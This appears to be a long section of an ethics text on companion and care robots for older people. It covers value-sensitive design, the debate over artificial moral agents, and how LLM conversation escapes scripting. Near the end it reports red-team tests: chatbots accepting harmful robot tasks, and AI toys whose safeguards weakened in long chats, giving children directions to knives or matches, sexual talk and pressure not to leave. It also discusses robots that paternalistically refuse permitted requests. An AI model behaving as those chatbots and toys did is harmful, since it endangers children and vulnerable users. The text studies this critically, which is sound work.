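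The researchers also had to interpret what the participants wrote. They used a single note, about whether robot feedback was even good, as their evidence for two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance. Poprcova and colleagues say that people with social anxiety must take part in the next stage. Until they do, the results are better read as experts' hypotheses about what such people value.

### From what people value to what is right

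Zhong and Schmiedel adopt a definition from value sensitive design, in which a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their subtitle refers to the values that "should be embedded" in robots. It takes an argument to get from what people consider important to what should be embedded. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers slide from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. If 60% of visitors have no concerns about robot pets, it doesn't follow that they are right to be unconcerned.

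A defender of consultation can supply the missing step by adding the moral premise that adults have a right to decide about their own lives. A broader premise, that designers should give people what they want, would also supply it but is implausible, because people sometimes want things that harm others. The right to decide about one's own life gives Annie's answer authority over her own robot, but gives the answers of 67 strangers at an exhibition no authority over it.

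The strangers' answers can still be evidence, because people often know things about their situation that designers do not, as the participants with MCI did when they raised stigma. But evidence can be mistaken or incomplete, so someone has to assess it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat a value as more than a preference, so others can ask for the reasons behind it.

Customisation avoids part of the problem. Pino and colleagues' participants wanted to choose a robot's appearance, behaviour and services. *What are the preferred characteristics of a service robot for the elderly*, a focus-group study in France, the Netherlands and the UK, found that potential users also expected to adapt the robot to their needs. If every owner chooses, the company does not have to design a single robot around an average opinion. But the company still decides which choices to offer, what the robot does if the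 owner changes nothing, and whether Louis may switch off the call for help.

### Users who have settled for little

People with few options may come to want only what they can get. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and the political theorist Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A nursing-home resident whose carers are always in a hurry might be delighted with a robot's small talk because she has stopped expecting any from people. In the Swiss study, one resident wanted to walk back from therapy alone to avoid overburdening the robot. This may have been politeness, a joke, or a habit learned among overworked staff. If it was a habit, a designer would be wrong to take it as a wish for less help.

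Draper and colleagues argue that accepting a robot's unwelcome features need not be an adaptive preference. Someone might choose a robot for its advantages and put up with the rest, just as someone might accept a car on condition that they give the neighbours lifts. If Marie stops cooperating, the provider could reasonably take the robot back, as long as its goals were reasonable and she understood them in advance.

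This is convincing when the person has a decent alternative. A driver who dislikes the condition can take the bus. If the robot is Marie's only company, losing it is a much heavier penalty, and the argument then depends on the British participant's assumption that nobody had forced the choice on her. As a partial remedy, Draper and colleagues suggest dividing the functions among several simpler robots. Marie could then refuse the one that prompts her to walk and keep the one that fetches things.

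Experience with a robot changes people's answers in ways that are hard to interpret. Luperto and Romeo report on a robot that monitored the cognitive abilities of ten people at home for at least ten weeks. The users generally accepted it, and it did its work without being too invasive. Perhaps the fear of surveillance people expressed in Paris was exaggerated, or perhaps people get used to being watched. Designers cannot tell which from a satisfaction survey. They could learn more by asking what a person would choose if a carer had time to visit, or by asking again after the person has tried something better.

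Designers should not dismiss every positive answer from users, though, because older people do not simply accept whatever researchers offer them. *Novel Technological Solutions for Assessment, Treatment, and Assistance in Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes a study in which people with MCI used a robot once a week for four weeks and found it easy to use and amusing, but not useful.

### When the family wants something else

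Pino and colleagues describe an earlier study of a device that would answer the questions people with dementia often repeat. Some people with dementia wanted detailed information about an event a week or two in advance. Some caregivers preferred to give it no more than half an hour before the event, because they would then face fewer questions. Both groups had good reasons, and choosing a time in between would suit neither.

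A vote would not help much either, because the result would depend on whom the researchers invited. Only five of the 23 participants in the Swiss study were residents. Residents associated respect with having their decisions accepted. Two of the three relatives did not share this idea, and one of them wanted a polite robot that also showed some authority.

All the groups did agree that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to attend therapy, though everyone except the residents wanted it to encourage those who were reluctant. They disagreed about residents who wanted to walk back alone, because caregivers feared that some could not judge the danger. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. They also recommend that it ask for consent before passing on health information. If Annie refuses her medicine, both recommendations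 seem to apply, and somebody has to decide whether her refusal is a safety matter to report or a private one.

Relatives may also have their own rights at stake. All three relatives in the Swiss study objected to the robot having information about residents' families, which could come out in a conversation in the corridor. They were protecting their own privacy, so a resident's permission would not be enough.

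Consultation can show that a conflict is narrower than it looked. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that used a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and thought the robot should stop filming on request. Caregivers considered observation part of their duty. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of the person's joints instead of storing the camera data. Caregivers could still learn of a fall without anyone having a recording of the person in the bathroom. A person who did not want any observation would still have grounds to object.

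### People who cannot take part fully

ACCOMPANY's robot was not for people with significant cognitive impairment, and in Pino and colleagues' study caregivers spoke for people with dementia. Caregivers can be well informed. One caregiver in Paris said her husband, who had used a telephone for over 70 years, now struggled with it, so she thought it utopian to expect him to learn to use a robot. But caregivers also have their own interests, such as having an evening without being asked the same questions repeatedly.

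Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory design for gerontechnology solutions*, instead asked older adults with neurocognitive disorders directly, in focus groups and interviews at four French establishments. This approach seems right, within its limits. A woman who could not weigh the risks of sharing data with a health plan might still be able to say that the robot's voice frightens her, so designers can match their questions to what each person can judge.

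They could also ask people with MCI, while they can still discuss it, what they would want if their condition got worse. But the earlier wish may conflict with the later one. A man who finds a robot seal humiliating at 70 may hold it happily at 85, and philosophers disagree about which attitude should count. Staff can take the robot away if he pushes it aside, and if he strokes it, they can tell that he enjoys it. But his behaviour doesn't show whether the robot is compatible with his dignity or whether his comfort depends on deception. Others have to judge that for him, because asking him more questions won't settle it.

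### Values nobody mentioned

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins expect the ethicist to add values that users and engineers have overlooked. Draper and colleagues did something like this within ACCOMPANY. When a person resisted a prompt, the project tended to have the robot or a carer suggest doing the activity together. Draper and colleagues object that this treats a refusal as a disguised request for company, as a parent might with a child who will not brush her teeth. Most people would take a younger adult's refusal at face value, and Draper and colleagues argue that the same norm should apply in old age.

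Draper and colleagues also considered what happens if the robot succeeds. Once Marie can walk well again, the provider might take the robot back, as a hospital takes back crutches. She might miss the other things it did for her, or walk less than she could so that she could keep it. They therefore want the provider to agree the terms of withdrawal with her before the robot arrives. Ranking Marie's present needs would probably not have produced that requirement.

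Bradwell and colleagues' results suggest why such additions are worthwhile. Only four of the 67 visitors mentioned deception unprompted, but when they rated it as an item on a list, the most common rating was 4. The list may have reminded people of something they already cared about, or it may have given them a new concern. An ethicist who raises a new value in a focus group also risks creating a concern that participants didn't have.

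A value that an ethicist adds is also only something that somebody values, so Hume's point applies to her as much as to the users. Her training does not entitle her to overrule them, but it should help her give reasons they can examine. If the value concerns only the user's own life, the user's informed rejection should normally settle the matter. For example, Annie may hear why some people find robot pets infantilising and still want one. Annie's answer carries less weight when the value protects someone else, such as a guest whose voice the microphone picks up.

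Ethicists also overlook some of users' concerns. The exhibition visitors rated unequal access as their greatest concern, yet Bradwell and colleagues note that earlier work had rarely discussed cost. A design team can respond by, for example, leaving out an expensive sensor, but it would then have to tell users what the cheaper robot could no longer detect.

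## Whether a robot companion needs moral judgement of its own

The older people in the ACCOMPANY groups disagreed about how much danger would justify overriding Louis after a fall. Designers can set that threshold before the robot reaches his home. Alternatively, they could build an artificial moral agent, a robot that finds Louis on the floor and decides for itself whether to override him.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building these robots and found them all inadequate. They wanted to shift the burden of proof to the people who pursue the project, rather than prove that it must fail. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, which collects separate statements by eight co-authors who often disagree with one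 another. Formosa and Ryan later wrote a fuller defence of the project.

### Being in a moral situation and having a moral role

Machine ethicists often call artificial moral agents inevitable, because robots are entering places where their actions can hurt people. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argues that almost any everyday decision can become a moral one if every option open to the robot might harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this criterion is too broad. An internet-connected fridge can harm its owner by leaking personal data, so on Scheutz's view it would need moral reasoning too.

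Their main reply is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, since the residents are frail and a badly behaved dog could hurt them. People train the dog to be safe and reliable, but they don't expect it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that go with a heart attack, and shows the result to the operator. A life may depend on that result, but the operator makes the decision and is responsible for it.

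The inevitability argument therefore has a problem whether or not robots in hospitals and homes take on moral roles. If they do, it is because people decided to give them those roles, and Corti shows that a machine can be valuable without one. If they don't, they are like the hospital's coffee machine, and machine ethics has nothing to add.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no moral reasoning, but they think some machines do. A person can make the decision when Corti is used, but there is no time to consult anyone when a driverless car is about to crash. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, adds that Corti was never autonomous, because it cannot send help by itself. If engineers automated the whole emergency service, the system would take over the operator's moral role along with the rest of the job. Fossa's test is whether the task requires moral agency when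 a person does it.

This is the best reply to the Corti example, because a design team can apply it to a task before building anything. It does not show that artificial moral agents are inevitable, though, since people still choose which tasks to automate. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) makes the same point with landmines, whose existence does not oblige any government to use them or to invent better ones. Even Adam Poulsen and Alan Winfield, who both defend research on artificial moral agents, deny that such agents are inevitable. Poulsen argues that healthcare will need them because there are too few carers.

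He also thinks a therapy dog that understood the residents' values would be better for them than an ordinary one. That is probably true, but people can reasonably keep an ordinary dog, so it only shows that moral understanding would be useful, not that a companion needs it.

### Answering a distressed person

A robot companion is harder to classify than the dog or Corti. Suppose Annie tells her robot at two in the morning that she has seen no point in getting up since her sister died. A person sitting with her would have to judge whether she was grieving or in danger, whether to ring her daughter against her wishes, and what to say in the meantime. By Fossa's test, a robot that takes over that person's whole job takes over a moral role.

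The therapy dog avoids the role because it cannot answer. Annie might feel better for talking to it, but she would not take its silence as advice, and a member of staff would be nearby. If a talking robot changes the subject, she may conclude that what she said was unimportant.

Designers can make the robot's role smaller by copying Corti. If Annie said something that clinicians had already identified as a sign of danger, the robot could tell her that it is calling someone and place the call. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, describes care robots that work this way. He treats a patient's needs as facts, and the robot follows rules that connect each fact to an action. Such a robot is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. It can still misunderstand Annie, with serious consequences, but its mistake would be factual rather than moral.

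Rosas thinks such rules may not be enough if the robot is supposed to make a patient feel cared for in a way related to love and friendship. It would have to adapt its expressions to many situations and balance the aims of healthcare against the patient's feelings. This description fits a companion better than a medicine dispenser. Rosas thinks it plausible that such a robot would need moral reasoning, though only in a limited domain.

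A robot companion can probably avoid deciding whether to raise the alarm, as long as somebody answers when it calls. Until they answer, it is much harder for the robot to avoid choosing how to talk to Annie, unless its makers script everything it says or have it say almost nothing.

### Harm and complexity

Another reason given for building artificial moral agents is that robots need ethics to keep them from hurting people, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines in other ways. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Machine ethicists who want more than safety have to say what else they want, and those who only want safe robots should call them safe, because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them.

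Formosa and Ryan point out that a safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either. Safety also doesn't settle what a robot should do when it has to choose between two people, or when safety conflicts with another value, as it does when a patient refuses medicine. In such cases, they want the robot to be a moral agent if leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa imagines a patient who is very weak but thinks clearly and has decided to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. Many people would say the robot wrongs her, even though it is safe.

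These cases show that ethics cannot be reduced to safety, but they do not show that the robot itself must make moral judgements. The makers of a feeding robot could design it to stop and call a nurse when the patient refuses food. Whether a robot needs its own judgement therefore depends largely on whether a person can take over in time. Nobody can during a crash, but there is usually time to phone someone when a patient refuses a meal or tablet.

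Part of the disagreement is about words. In a paper with colleagues, Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect an obstacle. An impatient user can take over the steering, but if they are about to hit something, the chair locks the controls and drives itself again. Poulsen calls letting the user steer an ethical decision because it gives them more independence. A design ethicist could say that the engineers made that decision when they gave the chair a manual mode and a safety override. Poulsen also reports a 102-participant study that found a care robot that adapts to each user's values acceptable and usable, but this result supports personal settings as much as moral reasoning.

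The argument from complexity, also used in the case for top-down rules, is that an unpredictable robot needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use such a robot. AlphaGo's designers cannot predict the program's next move in the board game Go, but this is harmless because its moves only affect the game.

Robbins later called a related idea "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, encloses the washing-up in a box, so it cannot hit anyone with a plate, as a humanoid robot might. Formosa and Ryan object that nobody can put barricades around a care robot or a companion. That is true of the robot's body. Designers can still enclose some of its functions, as ElliQ's developers did when they gave it no access to the user's financial data, but conversation is much harder to enclose.

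Winfield doesn't think complexity is a special reason to build moral agents, since all robots are somewhat unpredictable around people. The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, asks why people assume that a stranger means them no harm but won't assume the same of a complex machine. One answer is that people have a lifetime of experience with strangers and very little with robots that make moral decisions.

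### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists hope that moral constraints will make the public trust robots more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what people would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, the company should open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons morally. They also find it inconsistent to claim both that robots need ethics because their behaviour is unpredictable and that people will trust robots once they have ethics.

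The defenders make this argument cautiously. Formosa and Ryan concede that moral agency could reduce trust, for instance if a robot deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Winfield notes that no field trials have tested the claim. He thinks explanations matter more. An older person, in his view, should be able to ask a care robot what it would do if she fell and get an answer in plain language. A robot with fixed settings could answer that question by describing its settings.

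A moral robot might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that misuse is often hard to identify. They imagine a woman who has been drinking with her partner and tries to escape in her car when he becomes violent, but the car tests her breath and will not start.

Formosa and Ryan answer that an ordinary car cannot take her danger into account at all, whereas a moral agent could try to. Poulsen disagrees and would never make a breath-test device a moral agent, because it could face a choice in which either decision might do harm. Winfield adds that moral robots create their own risk of misuse. He and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code.

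### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give a more ordinary example of unclear misuse. An older person at home asks the robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings the wine, the user may be misusing the robot to damage their own health, or the robot may simply be a good robot that does what its user asks.

The machine ethicists disagree. Formosa and Ryan think a relative should usually fetch the drink, depending on how drunk the person is, because people are entitled to choices that are bad for their health. Poulsen puts wellbeing above pleasure, which counts against fetching the wine. Michael and Susan Anderson see a conflict between respecting autonomy and preventing harm, and would take the doctor's instructions into account. The doctor may have asked to hear about heavy drinking because it could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with a medicine.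 In that case, the robot should contact the doctor and refuse the request.

Neely's answer in Poulsen and colleagues depends on what the robot is for. If it serves as a second pair of hands, it should bring the wine, just as a grabbing tool picks up whatever its owner points it at. If it is responsible for the person's health, it should probably refuse, because the person agreed to some paternalism by accepting the robot. But Neely points out that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care a person's comfort can matter more than their health. She concludes that a care robot might need moral judgement to consider these factors.

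The variety of answers supports the critics' claim that misuse is hard to define. But it does not favour fixed settings over the robot's own judgement, because designers face the same disagreement when they choose the settings.

In an invented version of the case, Annie can no longer walk to the kitchen. When the robot arrived, she and her doctor agreed on a setting. After three glasses, the robot asks once whether she really wants another, and then brings it. It brings no alcohol while she is taking a medicine the doctor has marked as dangerous with alcohol.

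| Situation | Robot that obeys | Robot with the agreed setting | Robot that judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an ordinary evening. | Brings the wine | Asks once, then brings it | Brings it, if it gives enough weight to her autonomy |
| Annie has started a medicine marked as dangerous with alcohol. | Brings the wine | Refuses and explains why | Refuses, if it knows about the medicine |
| A guest drank two of the three glasses. | Brings the wine | Asks an unnecessary question | Brings it without asking, if it noticed who was drinking |
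| Annie is dying and her doctor now puts comfort first, but the old mark is still in place. | Brings the wine | Refuses until someone removes the mark | Brings it, if it knows that the aim of her care has changed |

The robot that obeys does well in every situation except the one where the wine could seriously harm Annie. The robot that judges for itself could do well in all four, but only if it has the right information and gives each consideration the right weight. Otherwise it might refuse Annie on an ordinary evening, and nothing she had agreed to would explain the refusal. The agreed setting also leads to mistakes, but they are easier to predict, and the doctor can correct the last of these by removing the mark.

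Neely's argument from prior consent also best supports the agreed setting, because Annie consented to a particular refusal. Accepting a care robot does not mean accepting whatever it later decides is good for her. She still needs a way to withdraw her consent. A competent adult could reasonably choose either a setting she can cancel at once, which serves only as a warning, or one she must wait until the next day to cancel, which still binds her when she changes her mind.

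A refusal has the greatest effect on people with disabilities. An owner who can walk can fetch the bottle herself, but Annie cannot. This is a good reason for the robot to obey by default and refuse only in a few cases she has agreed to.

### Better judgement and better understanding

Some machine ethicists expect robots to become better at morality than people, because robots would be impartial, consistent and tireless. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a robot's judgement better without a standard of moral truth, and that philosophers disagree about whether there is one. Emotions may also be necessary for good moral judgement. Even if robots were better, people who left moral decisions to them might lose the ability to make their own, a loss that the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling.

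Formosa and Ryan reply that a driver in a crash acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to consider what is at stake. They argue that it is better to consider a life-and-death decision than not to, whatever the truth about morality. This is a reasonable answer for cars, but it has little bearing on Annie's medicine, because her daughter can spend an evening thinking about a refusal and talk to her about it. Winfield is more sceptical. He says his own experiments, such as the one with two people and one hole, show that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans.

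Neely addresses moral deskilling by comparing moral machines to calculators, which have not stopped her from doing some arithmetic herself. Formosa and Ryan also expect people to have plenty of other chances to practise, but they advise caution in care work, because carers use important moral skills there. With a robot companion, a relative might lose practice if they no longer have to notice when Annie needs something.

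The last reason for giving robots moral judgement is that people would learn about morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because human moral behaviour depends more on emotions, situations and evolution than on ethical theories. Formosa and Ryan reply by citing a principle that MedEthEx extracted from experts' judgements. The Andersons say nobody had stated that principle before. The reply is fair, but it supports research rather than the sale of a product. Winfield likewise values moral robots as scientific experiments but doubts that it is wise to use them in the real world.

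### Keeping responsibility with people

Other critics worry more about who would answer for a robot's decisions than about how well it would judge. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues, in van Wynsberghe and Robbins' summary, that people will own robots and are therefore responsible for their existence and abilities. She thinks robots should serve people as tools (she used the word "slaves") and engineers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller similarly want designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". On this view, if Annie's robot calls nobody on the night she needs help, a person should have to explain why.

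Formosa and Ryan reply to Bryson that a simple robot that makes moral decisions in one domain has no important moral status, so people can use it as a tool without wronging it. They take the worry about responsibility more seriously. People might blame the robot instead of its maker, or find that nobody is fully responsible, and it is unclear how anyone could punish a robot. They answer that rules and conventions can divide responsibility among makers and owners, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

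In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa argues that Bryson and Johnson oppose only machines that are supposed to be fully responsible agents. He thinks they could accept a tool that works by itself within moral limits set by people. The Andersons also want the blame to fall on designers and builders, and consider it an advantage that their robots cannot be morally responsible. If Fossa is right, Bryson's argument does not apply to EthEl, the Andersons' reminder system, though it is still a reason not to tell Annie's family that the robot made the decision.

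That risk is realistic. In their 2025 survey *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues cite evidence that when people think an AI caused harm intentionally, they often blame the AI as well as its developers and the company. They warn that organisations could use moral machines to shield themselves from accountability. The engineers Sorenson studied already passed responsibility along a chain of companies and customers, and a robot that appeared to make its own decisions would let them pass responsibility to the robot too.

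### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect users from the technology while academics continued to study it. In 2019, Winfield called the proposal premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, and none were being developed commercially. If such agents became practical, he would want a public consultation first and then stricter regulation than for other robots.

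His objection is weaker now because a company could plausibly advertise ElliQ's written character or Google DeepMind's robot constitutions as moral reasoning, though people can dispute that description.

A stronger objection is that a moratorium goes further than the problem requires. If buyers mistake a safe machine for one that cares about them, regulators can forbid misleading claims and leave the machine on sale. A ban would also prevent adults from buying a robot whose limits they understand, including people who have no human carer. The risk of deskilling depends on how many decisions people hand over, so it justifies limits on use better than a ban on sales.

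The moratorium would also be easy to avoid. It covers robots whose makers claim they reason ethically, so a company could drop the claim and sell the same robot. A company could avoid a rule against misleading claims in the same way, but that matters less because the rule's only purpose is to prevent such claims.

### What is still in dispute

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept autonomous robots in hospitals and other morally charged places. Poulsen would put safe design first and give robots only limited moral freedom, within situations people have chosen beforehand. The Andersons would not let a machine work by itself in any domain without consensus about right conduct. Formosa and Ryan support moral agents only in some contexts, and think people should often keep the final decision.

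Sison and Redín raise a deeper objection. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that a moral agent chooses its own goals and exercises judgement in every part of life. A robot only chooses the means to a goal that people gave it, so skill in one domain, such as chess, does not make it a moral agent. On this view, EthEl follows instructions that happen to be about ethics. Sison and Redín still agree with Formosa and Ryan that people should decide case by case how to use such machines. Their argument therefore bears more on whether a design team should call EthEl a moral agent than on whether Annie should have it.

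Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and counted one in favour of artificial moral agents (by Formosa and Ryan), two against (one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins) and seven neutral. A single reviewer found the papers through keyword searches and citations and left out user studies and technical work, so the count describes a small philosophical literature. Reiter and colleagues conclude that artificial moral agents may be most suitable as aids to human ethical reasoning, without full moral autonomy, and that even this use needs more research.

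Google DeepMind's 2026 warning against relying on its newest robot model in healthcare supports the same conclusion, as does its test of whether models ask for human help.

The robot can ask for help only if a person is available. During the day, it can pass a hard decision to Annie's nurse. At two in the morning, it needs a staffed phone line, which somebody has to pay for. Without one, the robot has to follow a fixed rule or use its own judgement to decide whether to wake her daughter. Formosa and Ryan's argument for moral agents applies here, because no one else can make the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that a company should not sell the robot for use in that situation, but Annie would then have nobody to talk to at night.

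## Whether design can govern an open-ended interaction

Suppose Annie's robot has a staffed phone line to call at two in the morning. Until somebody answers, it still has to talk to her, and nobody at the company has written what it will say. Those few minutes suggest an argument against design ethics as a whole:

1. Design fixes a product's features for an intended use.
2. What a companion does to its user depends on an exchange that no specification fixes.
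3. Design cannot govern what it does not fix.
4. Design ethics therefore misses what matters most about a robot companion.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because they do not show that the conversation matters most. A missed insulin alert or a camera in the bedroom could harm Annie more than a clumsy sentence, and ordinary design decisions cover both the alert and the camera. But people buy a companion largely for its company, so it would still be a serious problem if design could not govern the conversation.

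### Design after the sale

Designers fix a kettle's features for an intended use before it leaves the factory. But Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024) report in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* that ElliQ's software changes every three to four weeks. Its designers are therefore still making decisions about robots that have been in people's kitchens for years.

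Owners may not want all of those decisions. When Moxie was new, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot and that camera images stayed there. By the time Embodied closed, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Moxie's conversations ran on a language model that needed a constant connection to remote servers. The change also affected families who had bought the robot with the earlier design.

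The premise is therefore wrong about robot companions, because their makers can keep changing the design after the sale. This helps the owner only if the maker uses that control well.

### What designers intend and what users get

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes distinguish *intended values*, which designers mean a product to serve, from *realised values*, which it serves in use. Designers can count on the two matching only when people use the product as expected, in the expected setting. For example, the tube inside a microwave oven first served national security by helping Britain detect German bombers in the Second World War, but in a kitchen it lets each member of a family eat when they like.

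Any robot companion can have this kind of gap between intention and effect. For example, a reminder meant to support Annie's independence can leave her unable to manage without it. But if people have written every sentence the robot can say, the team can read them all before the robot goes on sale, and can look through them for the cause when something goes wrong.

With a language model, the team has no complete list of replies to check, because Annie can say anything and the model composes a new reply each time. The model also takes the earlier conversation as part of its input, so the same question can get a different answer forty minutes later. The robot's maker may also depend on a model that another company trained for other users.

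The same sentence can mean different things in different settings. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone telling a robot to take a photo to a person and say that everything will be safe if they put $200 in the robot's hand. This sounds like blackmail in an office, but it could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

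### Tests of models that could run a robot

Azeem and colleagues used text alone to test language models on the kinds of decisions a robot would have to make. In the first set of tests, they gave two models unfinished sentences, such as one about the robot's facial expression when it sees a certain person. They varied the description of the person and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible endings.

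One of the models, Mistral 7b, predicted sadness as the most likely expression for a robot to show an "old" or "elderly" person. The other, GPT-3.5, gave the same result for blind and paralysed people. It also predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a Romani one, although the two words refer to the same group. A team that let such a model choose a companion's expressions could end up with a robot that looks sad whenever it meets an old person, which no designer would write as a requirement.

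In the second set, the researchers gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 and asked whether each task was acceptable. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted a task that took a mobility aid away from its user. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected a task that named "sexual predation", but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

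The researchers count a model as unsafe for general use on a robot if it fails even once, and all four did. That rule doesn't distinguish a model that makes one mistake from one that makes ten, and the main results come from a single run of chatbots that are now old. The shower room example will probably stay useful for longer. People who give a robot a bad order rarely name the offence, so designers should test the robot with orders that plainly describe the act.

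### Talking toys

For the report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four commercially available toys with built-in chatbots. The toys were FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's Grok, Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3 robot. Companies market toys like these for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the same technology as chatbots made for adults.

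Some of the toys told the testers where to find matches or knives, and two sometimes discouraged them from leaving. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers had not raised.

The group tested seven toys in 2026. According to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, the safeguards of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to weaken after about 20 minutes and those of the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. Both toys eventually produced sexually explicit talk. The Panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A small child could therefore continue a conversation that an older brother had started.

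Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao*, a Vietnamese report on the findings, quotes a representative of the group's Maryland branch as saying that all seven toys told testers where to find dangerous household objects. Two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

These tests do not show how often a child would hear such things, because the testers were trying to provoke bad answers. The group also campaigns for tighter rules on these toys, and its members give different accounts of how hard it was to get past the safeguards. R.J. Cross, a co-author of the report, told KERO that it took extended questioning, while Danny Katz, who runs the Colorado branch, said in Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* that with some toys it "hasn't been that difficult". Still, the tests are good evidence that a short check before sale can miss what a toy does later in a conversation.

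Researchers at the University of Cambridge instead watched children and their parents play with an AI toy, Curio's Gabbo. An Ars Technica article from May 2026, reposted on SoylentNews, describes their study. Gabbo did not talk about drugs, but it handled turn-taking badly, and the misunderstandings kept children from getting further with their play. A filter for bad content would not have flagged these misunderstandings. Toys like this also suit one child at a time, while children of that age tend to want to play with other people.

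### What older people want from a conversation

A company could avoid many of these problems by going back to scripted sentences, but its customers would probably be disappointed. Irfan and colleagues held four two-hour workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 and over. A researcher gave a two-minute demonstration of a robot running on GPT-3.5, and the participants then discussed everyday situations. They did not talk to the robot beforehand, because the researchers did not want its technical faults to limit what people asked for.

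The participants wanted a robot that remembers earlier conversations, encourages a lonely person to talk and stays quiet when others are present. They wanted it to explain a doctor's diagnosis and to respond with joy or sorrow to family news. They also wanted it to check who was speaking before it revealed anything private, and to forget a difficult episode with a relative if asked.

The participants were describing wishes for an imagined robot, and they might feel differently after a month with a real one. When older adults talked to the same robot after the discussions, the researchers found frequent interruptions, repetitive and superficial conversation, and confusion caused by outdated or incorrect information. But most of what the participants asked for would make the exchange more open-ended.

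The argument is therefore right that a companion's effect depends on an exchange that no specification fixes, but the effect also depends on design. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma and Miko 3 had improved by the 2026 tests, and that the safeguards of another toy, the Ebloma ILY Yeti, generally blocked mature content. The makers of all these toys had to deal with unscripted conversation, and some did so much better than others.

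### Governing what nobody has scripted

The argument is weakest where it claims that design cannot govern what it does not determine. A debating club's rules settle who may speak, for how long, and when the chair may step in, without determining what anyone will say. The designers of a robot companion can set similar limits, although each has a drawback.

A company can restrict what its robot talks about. Miko's maker now lets parents switch off the chatbot while keeping the games and stories already loaded on the robot. This works because a parent can do without the chatbot, but Annie would lose most of what she wanted. If the company instead bans only talk about death, to avoid saying something harmful, the robot will change the subject when she mentions her sister.

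Small changes to the instructions can also help. When Azeem and colleagues asked the chatbots to judge whether a task was acceptable as well as how difficult it was, the share of wrong decisions fell from about a fifth to about an eighth, which is still far too many. A robot constitution is a more elaborate form of such instructions. Azeem and colleagues also suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe, engineers might instead validate the robot for a particular setting. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that ethical evaluation should begin with a specific use and form of interaction.

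Defaults matter because many owners will never change them. Murray and colleagues found that the toys listened in three ways. One recorded only while the child held down a button, another responded to a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the child stopped speaking, and a third listened all the time. The button protects privacy best, but Annie could not reach it after a fall. Constant listening might pick up her call for help, but also everything her guests say. Some of the Swedish participants wanted things that would require constant listening, such as having the robot listen quietly to a game with friends and discuss it later.

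A default also has to work. In the 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo's camera took pictures unexpectedly even with the toy's "Minor Mode" switched on.

The robot can hand a conversation over to a person, but this requires paid staff and takes away some of Annie's privacy. Whoever takes the call needs to know what she has just said, and she may have told the robot because no person was listening. The designers could let her choose in advance whether the robot passes on a summary or only a request to ring her. A summary would help the person who takes the call but reveal more of what she said.

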